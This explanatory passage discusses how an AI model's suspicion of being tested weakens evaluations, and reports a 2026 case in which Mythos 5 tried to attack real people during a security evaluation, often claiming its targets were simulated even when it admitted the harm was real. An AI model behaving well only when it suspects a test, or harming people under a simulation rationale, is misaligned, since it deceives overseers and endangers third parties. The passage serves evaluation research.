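If the model suspects a test in 90% of runs and always behaves well when it does, its good behaviour provides almost no evidence. This is the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't always act on it. Cheating remains just as informative, since on these assumptions the model cheats only when it isn't suspicious.

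Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that the people it could hurt aren't real. During a security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

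Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model directly whether an attack would harm real people, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said yes. Its talk of simulation may therefore have been closer to a rationalisation than to a belief that the attack was harmless. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
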